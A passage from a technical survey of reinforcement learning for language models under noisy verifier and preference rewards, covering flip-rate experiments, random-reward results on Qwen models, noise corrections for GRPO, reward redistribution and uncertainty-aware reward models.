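Independent flips differ most visibly from whole-table flips in a group where all 16 programs are correct. A whole-table flip leaves the rewards equal, so every advantage remains zero. If the verifier instead flips only one program's outcome, that program gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other 15 get +0.26 each. At a 10% flip rate, about 81% of all-correct groups contain at least one independent flip. The resulting updates cancel on average, but they add noise on problems the policy has already mastered.

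Plesner and colleagues ran their largest experiment on whole-table flips with Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.487 before training. The next table shows averages of two evaluations near the end of training, with intervals for the difference from clean training.

| Flip rate | J | Runs | Score | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
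| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At flip rates up to 20%, the estimated loss is below one point, but the intervals include a loss of about three points. The intervals also cover only variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so performance on other problems is less certain. At 50%, the runs' scores varied widely and their average fell below the untrained model's score. A J of 0 means that the verifier gives the model no systematic push, but random updates can still damage it. The rewards still carried some information at that rate, because the software deducted 0.25 from responses without a code block and never flipped that penalty.

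The formula (1 − 2p) × A gives the average gradient for a fixed group before the algorithm caps large changes in token probabilities. The cap and the optimiser are both non-linear, so training at a 20% flip rate may not simply slow to 60% of normal speed. In a smaller check on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% of groups flipped.

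Plesner and colleagues also varied the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, but their design could not show which error harms learning more. For each group, one random decision determined whether every pass became a failure, and another determined whether every failure became a pass. When either error occurred alone, all rewards in the group became equal and provided no learning signal. Swapping the two rates therefore left the distribution of advantages unchanged.

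### When random errors lower the final score

With a KL penalty, random errors affect the final policy as well as the speed of learning. Under the exact solution from the first section, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of a correct program by exp(1/beta). Random errors shrink the expected reward gap between correct and incorrect programs to J, so the factor becomes exp(J/beta). Suppose the reference policy writes a correct program 10% of the time and beta is 0.5. The ideal policy then reaches 45% with a perfect verifier but only 31% with a J of 0.7, however long training lasts. With a beta of 0.1, the drop is negligible, from 99.96% to 99.2%. Rad and colleagues derive a similar balance for GRPO, in which the penalty's pull towards the reference policy stops learning at a point that depends on J.

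A fixed training budget has a similar practical effect, because a run that learns more slowly ends with a lower score. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no cap on changes in token probability. Independent flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. In a short follow-up, restoring the cap raised the score under noisy rewards by about 6 points, so part of the loss came from the training set-up.

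The effect of reward errors also depends on the base model. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a 50% rate of random false negatives lowered the final score of an OLMo model but only delayed learning in the other models. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular model will learn within a given training budget.

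Zhu and Kang's paper, whose title calls noisy data "destructive", seems to contradict Plesner and colleagues because the two papers studied different errors. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answer keys with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give, so the errors were systematic. Their models lost 1.5 points on average across five mathematics benchmarks when 10% of the keys were wrong, and 9.8 points when all of them were. The 9.8-point loss is surprisingly small, because the theory predicts a collapse in that case. When every key is wrong, correct answers never earn a reward and some wrong ones do, which makes J negative.

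### Why random rewards improved one family of models

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports a more striking exception in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics. Training it with rewards from a coin flip, for which J is 0, raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong key raised it by 24.1.

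The effect was largely limited to Alibaba's models. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the same uninformative rewards. The gains also shrank on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems postdate the models' training data. The substitute rewards changed scores there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards still did clearly better.

Researchers have proposed three explanations. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a cap on probability changes that GRPO takes from PPO. With a cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.2% in one round of updates before further increases stop counting, while one at 50% can rise to 60%. Random rewards push token probabilities up and down equally often, but the cap stops increases sooner for unlikely tokens, so training could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

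Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reasoned by writing Python code in 65% of its answers. It couldn't run the code, but these answers were far more accurate than the rest. Under random rewards, the share rose to 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin each answer by saying it would use Python. This raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. These results support the claim that training led Qwen2.5-Math-7B to use an existing skill more often, but they don't show that clipping caused this. Without clipping, results varied widely between runs, and some improved by chance.

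*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes the role of clipping. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without it. They also calculate that the ordinary update term is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because under random rewards the ordinary term averages to zero, while a small consistent bias can accumulate.

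Chen and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to model strength. A distilled Llama model, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, though without clipping it broke down around step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when the training problems were harder. Chen and colleagues support their explanation with a formula for the advantage that correct answers lose under random rewards. In a group of G answers with c correct, the expected reduction is c(G − c)/G, which shrinks as c rises above G/2.

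However, that quantity equals the entire signal a perfect verifier would have given, and random rewards remove all of it on average, whatever the model's strength. A strong model has less signal to lose, which may explain why its training is steadier, but the formula does not explain why a model would improve.

The third explanation is contamination, where the test problems were in the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by showing models the first 60% of each problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. They also report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark. If the model has memorised many answers, random updates may just make it reproduce them more reliably.

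*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traced this process to particular layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. The study counted questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion. Chen and colleagues offer their distilled Llama as evidence against contamination, but it is a poor counterexample because they describe both its base model and its teacher as contaminated on MATH-500.

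Some of the apparent gain may also come from a low starting score. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the *Spurious Rewards* team found that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that many reported gains from reinforcement learning look large because researchers understated the original model's ability.

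Contamination best explains the difference between old and new problems, but the Python experiments show that Qwen2.5-Math also had a useful behavior that training could bring out. Both can contribute, and results on AIME 2025 can't show how much each does, because its problems are harder as well as newer and the model-strength explanation also predicts smaller gains on harder problems.

Coin-flip rewards have shown no comparable benefit on code. Rad and colleagues saw a gain of 0.6 points, and Qwen3 8B got worse on average when Plesner and colleagues flipped the rewards in half of its groups. A coin-flip run on the same model and benchmark is a useful control for testing a new reward. If it also raises the score, an improvement under the new reward is not evidence that the reward carries information.

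## Correcting noisy or delayed rewards without more human labels

When J is positive, random verifier errors weaken the learning signal but don't change its direction. A developer who knows the verifier's false positive and false negative rates can restore the signal's average strength with simple arithmetic.

### Undoing known error rates

Under random errors, the average observed reward is FPR + J × r*. Solving for r* gives

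corrected reward = (r~ − FPR) / J

With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, J is 0.7, so the corrected reward is 1.286 for a pass and −0.143 for a fail. A correct program passes 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. A wrong program passes 10% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. The correction improves only the averages, so a wrong program that passes still gets 1.286.

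Natarajan and colleagues derived this correction in 2013 for classifiers trained on mislabelled data. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, extended it to reinforcement learning and to more than two reward levels. Their confusion matrix C lists, for each intended reward, the probability of observing each possible reward. Multiplying the list of reward levels by the inverse of C gives the corrected rewards. With two levels, this reduces to the formula above, and the determinant of C is J. When J is 0, the verdicts carry no information, so C has no inverse.

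Dividing by J also magnifies the noise. If half the programs are correct, the corrected reward in the example has a variance of 0.505, about twice the 0.25 of error-free rewards. For a verifier with a J of 0.1, the variance can be about 100 times that of error-free rewards. Wang and colleagues prove a matching upper bound for a form of Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action. The number of samples it needs grows at most in proportion to 1/J². They suggest mixing raw and corrected rewards when the variance is too high, although this brings back some bias.

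When a policy writes one response per prompt, the baseline already removes the constant false positive rate. But in games of variable length, a constant shift in the reward can change the best strategy. If 60% of CartPole's +1 rewards flip to −1, each step earns an average of −0.2, and the agent does best by dropping the pole at once. In one of Wang and colleagues' heavy-noise settings, Q-learning scored 56.6 out of a possible 200 with uncorrected rewards, 177.6 with rewards corrected using known error rates, and 172.1 with rewards corrected using estimated ones.

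The agent estimates the error rates by collecting the rewards it has seen for the same action in the same state, treating the most common one as correct and counting the others as errors. For this to work, the intended reward must stay fixed, the agent must revisit the same states and actions, and errors must not outnumber correct rewards. The method rarely suits language models, because they seldom write the same program twice, or deterministic checkers, because they give the same wrong reward each time.

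For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues sort the values into bins, but finer bins require estimating a larger matrix. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) also defines its matrix over intervals, but leaves the observed rewards continuous.

### Why GRPO cancels the correction

GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any shift or positive rescaling of the rewards. If four programs receive verdicts of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the corrected rewards are 1.286, −0.143, −0.143 and 1.286. Their mean is 0.571 and their standard deviation is 0.714, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, the same as without the correction.

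El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, offer two ways around this. One is to use Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. The other is to divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. They get it by subtracting the verifier's contribution from the variance of the corrected rewards:

error-free variance ≈ variance of corrected rewards − [m × FNR × (1 − FNR) + (1 − m) × FPR × (1 − FPR)] / J²

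Here m is the group's mean corrected reward. When half the programs are correct, the example gives 0.505 − 0.255 = 0.25, which is the correct value. The estimate is less reliable for small groups. If seven of eight programs pass, it is −0.087, because even if all eight were correct, the verifier's false negatives would produce more than one failure on average. The algorithm then replaces the estimate with a small positive floor, and the choice of floor determines the size of the update. Plesner and colleagues also point out that normalising a group is a non-linear step, so equal expected rewards need not give equal expected advantages.

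El Mansouri and colleagues first tested Dr. GRPO with known error rates. The table shows their results for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, where training with error-free rewards reached 74.3%. The variance column shows the corrected reward's variance divided by the error-free reward's variance when half the answers are correct.

| FPR, FNR | J | Pass and fail become | Variance | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
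|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 1.19, −0.06 | 1.5× | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.29, −0.14 | 2.0× | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.60, −0.40 | 4.0× | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.33, −1.00 | 11× | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 6.00, −4.00 | 99× | 48.4% | 56.3% |

Across five models and two mathematics benchmarks, the correction raised accuracy in all 16 comparisons, by 0.5 to 15.5 points, even though it adds no information about any individual response. With one pair of rates for the whole dataset, it only multiplies every Dr. GRPO advantage by 1/J. Keeping the raw rewards and multiplying beta, the weight of the KL penalty, by J would give the same objective up to a constant factor. These runs used a KL penalty, which holds the policy closer to its starting point when noise weakens the reward, so much of the gain may come from restoring the reward's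 strength relative to the penalty. A run with raw rewards and a smaller beta would test this.

The next experiments used real reward models with unknown error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of GSM8K's training problems, about 1,494, and altered half of the correct answers. They then counted how often each reward model rejected the correct answers and accepted the altered ones. The dataset already included the correct answers, so this required no new labels. But an altered number may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes, in which case the method would underestimate the false positive rate.

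The two mathematics reward models had estimated J values of 0.46 and 0.59, and correcting their rewards added 2.3 to 6.7 points with Dr. GRPO. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction added 1.5 points for one policy and 0.1 for another.

One result suggests that chance differences between runs are as large as some of these gains. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran GRPO with corrected rewards and the ordinary divisor, which is algebraically the same as no correction. With one reward model, this version scored 72.8%, while uncorrected training scored 76.5%. They interpret the drop as evidence that the new divisor is necessary, but equivalent algorithms should differ only by chance. The full correction scored 79.1%, and its gain of 2.65 points over uncorrected training is smaller than the 3.65-point gap between the two equivalent versions.

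### Estimating the rates with a second checker

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, describe two corrections. The backward correction is the formula above and requires both error rates. The forward correction reweights the terms of the policy gradient so that the expected update points in the right direction, and it requires only the FNR.

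One way to get this property is to give each accepted response a weight equal to the FNR and each rejected one a weight of FNR − 1. With an FNR of 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8, so a correct response has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. With an FPR of 0.1, a wrong response averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. The gap between the averages is J, so the update pushes against wrong responses whenever J is positive. This method also avoids dividing by J, which would inflate the noise. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the forward correction converged faster than the backward one and stayed stable under heavier noise.

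These weights differ from the raw verdicts only by a constant, which group normalisation would also cancel. Gupta and Joshi report that the corrections therefore come after normalisation.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate (FNR), the share of correct answers that a rule-based checker rejects, by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers during training. Suppose the checker accepts 690 of 1,000 answers, and the language model finds that 11 of 31 sampled rejections were correct. That implies about 110 of all 310 rejected answers were correct. If nearly all the accepted answers are correct, as is usual for rule-based checkers, the FNR is about 110 / (690 + 110), or 14%. Any mistakes the language model makes will affect this estimate.

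Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 for uncorrected training, when false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

A second checker can also correct individual verdicts. Xu and colleagues' TinyV sends rejected answers to a small model and changes the reward if that model accepts them. Gupta and Joshi put its gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6% more time per training step. The studies used different set-ups, but correcting verdicts appears to help at least as much as estimating an error rate, and it does not require errors to be random. The main risk is that the second checker will accept wrong answers, and Xu and colleagues did not report how many their small model accepted.

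### Wrong answers that the model already prefers

A single pair of error rates cannot describe a dataset in which some answer keys are right and others are wrong. Suppose half of the keys contain a mistake that the model often makes. J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates, is 1 on prompts with a correct key and negative on the others. Correcting with the average rates rescales both groups equally, so the prompts with wrong keys still push the policy toward wrong answers.

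Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on such data using the true noise rates, which a developer would not normally know. With half of the keys wrong, neither this correction nor any of four other GRPO variants beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark. All five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean keys. On the real annotation errors in BIRD, models trained with the forward correction were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than those trained on repaired data, and the correction clearly harmed one large model.

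When every answer key was wrong, the model earned an average reward 149% higher than with correct keys, and its outputs became less varied. The model already tended to give those wrong answers, so training rewarded it for repeating them, which helps explain the failure.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* also starts from the point that a wrong key matters only if the policy can produce the matching answer. Its method replaces doubtful keys during training with the policy's own majority answer, and the paper reports average gains of 3.6% to 3.9% on mathematics benchmarks similar to the training data. But the majority is often wrong on hard problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, it was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of questions from the AIME 2024 competition. A majority vote also can't correct a wrong key that matches the model's most common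 answer.

### Late rewards and learned estimates

An agent can learn slowly from a delayed reward even when the reward is accurate. Suppose the coding assistant takes 100 actions, such as opening files, editing code and running programs, and receives one reward at the end. For simplicity, assume each action independently adds 0 or 1 to that reward with equal probability. A single action moves the total by 0.5 above or below its average, while the other 99 add random variation with a standard deviation of about 5. The policy gradient credits every action with the total reward, so the assistant must average over about 100 episodes to reduce the noise to the size of one action's effect.

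Discounting reduces the noise from distant rewards, but it also hides real long-term effects.

Part of the variance may come from the reward signal itself. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Romoff and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards and used its predictions in place of the sampled rewards. The predictions fluctuate less because they draw on many past observations. Agents trained this way learned better under several types of noise.

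However, a network trained this way learns the average observed reward, FPR + J × r*, so it keeps any bias in the signal. It can also mispredict rewards in states the agent has rarely visited. Wang and colleagues tested a simple version on CartPole that used a running average of past rewards. Averaging alone generally failed to produce the best policy, but combining it with the confusion-matrix correction sped up learning or raised the score in several cases.

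### Spreading a late reward over earlier steps

Arjona-Medina and colleagues took a different approach to delay in *RUDDER* (2018). They train a network to predict the final return from the episode so far, and pay the agent at each step for the change in that prediction:

new reward at step t = prediction after step t − prediction before step t

Suppose the network gives the coding assistant a 40% chance of success at the start. The prediction rises to 50% when the assistant opens the right file and to 80% when it finds the bug. It falls to 30% after a careless edit, then reaches 100% once the assistant fixes the edit and the tests pass. The new rewards are +0.1, +0.3, −0.5 and +0.7. They add up to 0.6, which is the final reward of 1 minus the initial prediction of 0.4.

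The agent's actions cannot affect the initial prediction, so the new rewards rank policies in the same order as the original rewards if the last prediction equals the true return and there is no discounting. If the earlier predictions are also accurate, future rewards average zero from any point in the episode. The agent can then judge an action by its immediate reward and avoid the noise from later rewards.

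That shortcut can reward the wrong actions when the network's predictions are wrong. If the assistant opens the README file mostly on easy tasks, the network may raise its prediction whenever the file is open, which rewards the assistant for opening it even though doing so does not help. The network also learns from episodes produced by earlier policies, so its predictions can become outdated as the policy improves.

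On artificial tasks with long delays, *RUDDER* learned much faster than standard methods. It also improved PPO's scores on Atari games, most clearly where rewards came late. However, *RUDDER* needs some successful episodes, which are scarce in hard tasks. A successor, *Align-RUDDER* (2020), replaced *RUDDER*'s network with a model built by aligning a few demonstrations, much as biologists align DNA sequences. It mined a diamond in Minecraft, although not often.

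Other researchers fit a separate reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the observed return. *Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren and colleagues, 2021) does this on random subsets of steps to keep the computation manageable in long episodes. The method is misspecified when steps matter only in combination. Suppose the return is 1 if the agent gets two steps right and 0 otherwise, and it gets each one right half the time, independently. The best additive fit predicts 0.75 when both are right, 0.25 when one is, and −0.25 when neither is, so every prediction is off by 0.25.

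*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a reward model's attention weights to divide its score among the tokens of a language model's response. Chan and colleagues reported faster and more stable training. The method cannot correct a wrong score, because the total stays the same. If the reward model scores a bad response too highly, the method spreads the excess reward across the response's tokens.

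### Losses for mislabelled comparisons

Preference labels can also be wrong. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters sometimes choose the worse option when the two are close in quality, but almost never when one is much better. Clicking the wrong button, however, is equally likely on easy and hard pairs. Noise-robust losses account for such mistakes.

Let d be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, let L(d) = −log sigmoid(d) be the usual loss, and let q be the probability that a label is reversed. The counterpart of the backward correction is

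corrected loss = [(1 − q) × L(d) − q × L(−d)] / (1 − 2q)

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over random reversals. The divisor equals the J of a verifier whose two error rates are both q, so the variance again grows as the labels get closer to random. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan derived this version in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) for direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

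The table compares it with four alternatives. The last column shows how strongly each loss changes the score gap when a rater picks a response that the model scores 5 points lower, with q set to 0.1.

| Loss | Formula | Assumption about errors | Strength of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L(d) | They depend only on the score gap | 0.99 |
| Smoothed | (1 − q) × L(d) + q × L(−d) | Any label may be reversed, at one common rate | 0.89 |
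| Corrected | As above | The same, and the rate is known | 1.12 |
| Mixture | −log[(1 − q) × sigmoid(d) + q × sigmoid(−d)] | The same, on top of Bradley-Terry noise | 0.05 |
| Outlier | L(d + offset) + w × size of offset | A few labels are wrong, for any reason | At most w |

The mixture loss gives the surprising label almost no weight, on the assumption that it is probably a mistake. Christiano and colleagues used a form of this loss in 2017, assuming that raters choose at random 10% of the time, which corresponds to a q of 0.05. This protects a good reward model from bad labels, but it also slows the correction of a confidently wrong one. The corrected loss responds to the surprising label more strongly than the standard loss does, so other labels have to cancel the effect of mistaken ones. It also has no lower limit, because widening the reward gap on a pair labelled as expected keeps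 reducing it, so training needs some other restraint.

Mitchell proposed the smoothed loss for direct preference optimisation in 2023. It discourages extreme scores. When all labels on a pair agree and q is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by about 2.2 points. Bukharin and colleagues' 2024 outlier loss gives each comparison its own offset, which can account for a bad label but adds a penalty set by the weight w.

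Using a single reversal rate assumes that careful and careless raters make errors equally often. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate a separate confusion matrix for each rater, but their method needs several people to label the same items. It also assumes that a rater's errors don't depend on any property of the item other than its correct label. Tired raters who favour short programs violate that assumption, as does a minority with different tastes, whose honest choices these losses can wrongly treat as errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which noise tied to features of the options badly degraded a leading noise-robust method in some settings. In those settings, a method with no explicit noise handling often did better.

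## Measuring how unsure a reward model is

Even a reward model trained with a noise-robust loss gives only one score, r, per response. An uncertainty-aware reward model also gives a number, u, that estimates how far off r may be. *RewardUQ* puts the most common designs into one form, in which the plausible scores run from r − c × u to r + c × u and the developer chooses the multiplier c. The intervals for two responses give bounds on the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. If the loop scores 2 ± 0.5 and the recursive version scores 1 ± 0.5, the gap lies between 0 and 2. The probability that a rater prefers the loop is then between 50% and 88%, with 73% as the single best prediction.

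The methods differ in how they compute u, what it costs and which kind of uncertainty it reflects.

| Method | Cost of scoring one response | Uncertainty captured |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble of K models | K passes through K complete models | Epistemic |
| K small heads on a frozen backbone | One pass, plus K small networks | Epistemic, taking the backbone's features as given |
| K LoRA adapters | K passes, with one copy of the backbone in memory | Epistemic |
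| Dropout at prediction time | Up to K passes, depending on where the dropout happens | Epistemic, but only roughly |
| Bayesian linear head | One pass, plus a matrix product | Epistemic, for the last layer's weights only |
| Mean-variance model | One pass | Aleatoric |
| Quantile model with conformal intervals | One pass, after a one-off calibration on held-out ratings | Mostly aleatoric |

### Training several models

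An ensemble consists of K reward models that start from different random seeds and sometimes train on different resamples of the data. The mean of their outputs is the score, and the standard deviation is u. The members should agree where the labels determine the reward well, but elsewhere they extrapolate differently.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times per task to get 25 reward models for each task. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

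An ensemble with few members gives only a rough estimate of the spread in their scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the relative error of the estimated variance as the square root of 2/(K − 1) for normally distributed scores, where K is the number of members. The error is 71% with five members and still 32% with 20. Few developers can afford 20 full reward models, so in cheaper variants the members share most of the network.

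One variant freezes the language model, called the backbone, and trains only small networks, called heads, on top of it. The backbone turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text, and every head takes the same embedding as input. *RewardUQ* used 20 heads with two layers of 128 units each. A penalty kept each head close to its own random starting weights, so that the heads stayed different. However, any flaw in the embedding affects all the heads. If the backbone gives a useless lookup table nearly the same embedding as a correct program, all 20 heads will overrate the lookup table.

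Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the members differ throughout the network. It freezes each large weight matrix and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 parameters, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. *RewardUQ* trained eight such adapters.

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero. Developers normally use it only during training, but leaving it on at prediction time gives a different score on each pass. The standard deviation of those scores is u. The version in *RewardUQ* calculates rewards from the policy instead of a separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution for a KL-penalised policy gives a reward of beta × log(policy probability / reference probability) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Twenty random dropout patterns then give 20 rewards.

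*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites research showing that dropout approximates the range of plausible models poorly. One likely reason is that the developer chooses the dropout rate. In a linear model with a fixed rate, the spread of predictions depends on that rate and on the weights, and it doesn't necessarily shrink as more labels are added.

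### A formula for the last layer

If the score is a weighted sum of the embedding's values, a developer can compute u without training any copies. A Bayesian linear head starts with a normal prior over the weights and finds the weights that best fit the prior and the data together. It then approximates the other plausible weights with a bell curve whose width matches the curvature of the loss at that point. This is the Laplace approximation, and it gives

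u² = zᵀ H⁻¹ z, where H = lambda × I + sum of w × (z(A) − z(B)) (z(A) − z(B))ᵀ

The sum runs over the training comparisons, I is the identity matrix, and lambda is the strength of the prior. The weight w is p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the rater picks A.

Suppose the embedding has two features, one for speed and one for comments, and lambda and every w are 1. In each of 99 comparisons, the two programs differ by one unit in speed and not at all in comments. H then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A program with one unit of speed has a u of 0.1, while a program with one unit of comments has a u of 1, the same as before any labels were collected. So u stays large for features that raters have had no chance to judge.

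Computing u takes one pass through the backbone and a multiplication by a d-by-d matrix, where d is the length of the embedding. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the approximation to a head with about 512 parameters after ordinary training, so the training procedure doesn't change.

*RewardUQ* omits w so that each new comparison adds one term to H. Since w is never more than 0.25, this gives each comparison at least four times its correct weight and cuts u by half or more wherever the data outweigh the prior. It also gives a comparison with a 99% predictable answer the same weight as a toss-up, although the correct weights are 0.01 and 0.25. A fixed multiplier c can correct the overall shrinkage of u but not the relative weights of the comparisons.

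The bell curve covers only the weights of the last layer. If the backbone's features omit something raters care about, the model is misspecified, and the score can be wrong even when u is small. Zhou and Biyik account for uncertainty beyond the last layer without tracking every parameter. They choose 200 directions in which the parameters can move together, keep a bell curve over positions along them, and update it after each label with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements.

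In simulated control tasks with 60 comparisons each, Zhou and Biyik's method trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of five. The networks had only two layers of 64 units, and they say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models built on large language models.

### Predicting a spread instead of a single score

A mean-variance model has two outputs for each response, a mean score and a variance, like the distributional preference learning described earlier. If both scores vary normally around their means, the probability of preferring A is

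Phi((mean of A − mean of B) / square root of (variance of A + variance of B))

where Phi is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 1 between the means, the prediction is 84% if the variances add up to 1 and 63% if they add up to 9. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) applies this model to image generation, where the variance can differ for every partly generated image.

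The mean and variance are hard to separate because multiplying every mean by 10 and every variance by 100 leaves all the predictions unchanged. Training therefore has to fix the scale in some other way. The variance also doesn't reliably show where labels are scarce. For a program unlike any in the training data, the network has to extrapolate both the mean and the variance, and it can output a low variance.

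A quantile model does not assume a bell curve. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one on numerical ratings in four steps:

1. The network predicts several quantiles of the rating, for example the 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% points. Its "pinball" loss is lopsided. For the 90% point, a prediction one unit too low costs 0.9 and a prediction one unit too high costs 0.1, so the loss is lowest when 90% of ratings fall below the prediction.
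2. The median serves as the score. Each gap between neighbouring quantiles should contain about 10% of the ratings.
3. The developer sets aside some rated responses. For each one, a program counts how many adjacent gaps it must join, always choosing the narrowest block, before the block contains the actual rating.
4. With 999 such responses and a target of 90%, the 900th smallest count becomes the standard. If it is nine, every new response gets its narrowest block of nine gaps as an interval, and the width of that interval measures the uncertainty.

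Steps 3 and 4 are a form of conformal prediction, which guarantees that on average at least 90% of new ratings will fall inside their intervals, even if the network's quantiles are wrong, as long as the new responses come from the same source as the held-out ones. A policy in training breaks this condition because its responses keep changing. Even when the condition holds, coverage can vary, with intervals containing 95% of the ratings for familiar programs and 60% for strange ones. Pan and colleagues prove coverage for each individual response only in the limit of unlimited data, with accurate quantiles and single-peaked ratings.

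Pan and colleagues tested how accurately each method predicted ratings on the half of the responses where its estimated uncertainty was lowest. On UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated responses, their model explained 79% of the variation in ratings, compared with 63% for an ensemble, 61% for dropout, and 56% for an ordinary model on a random half. A high score can reflect better rating predictions, better uncertainty estimates, or both. The experiments involved no policy training, although the abstract reports a reduction in reward hacking.

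An interval can also meet its coverage target but be too wide to be useful. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) applied conformal methods to judge models that rate answers about images from 1 to 5. Where the available features predicted the ratings poorly, the quantile-based intervals covered almost the whole scale, so they contained nearly every true rating but did not show which scores were reliable and which were guesses. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) found a similar trade-off for judges of text. Quantile methods reached about 90% coverage with the widest intervals, while some methods with narrower intervals often fell below 85%.

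### Giving every member the same zero

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so each member of an ensemble can add its own constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt. Suppose three members score two programs as follows.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 5 | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Recursive version | 4 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Gap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

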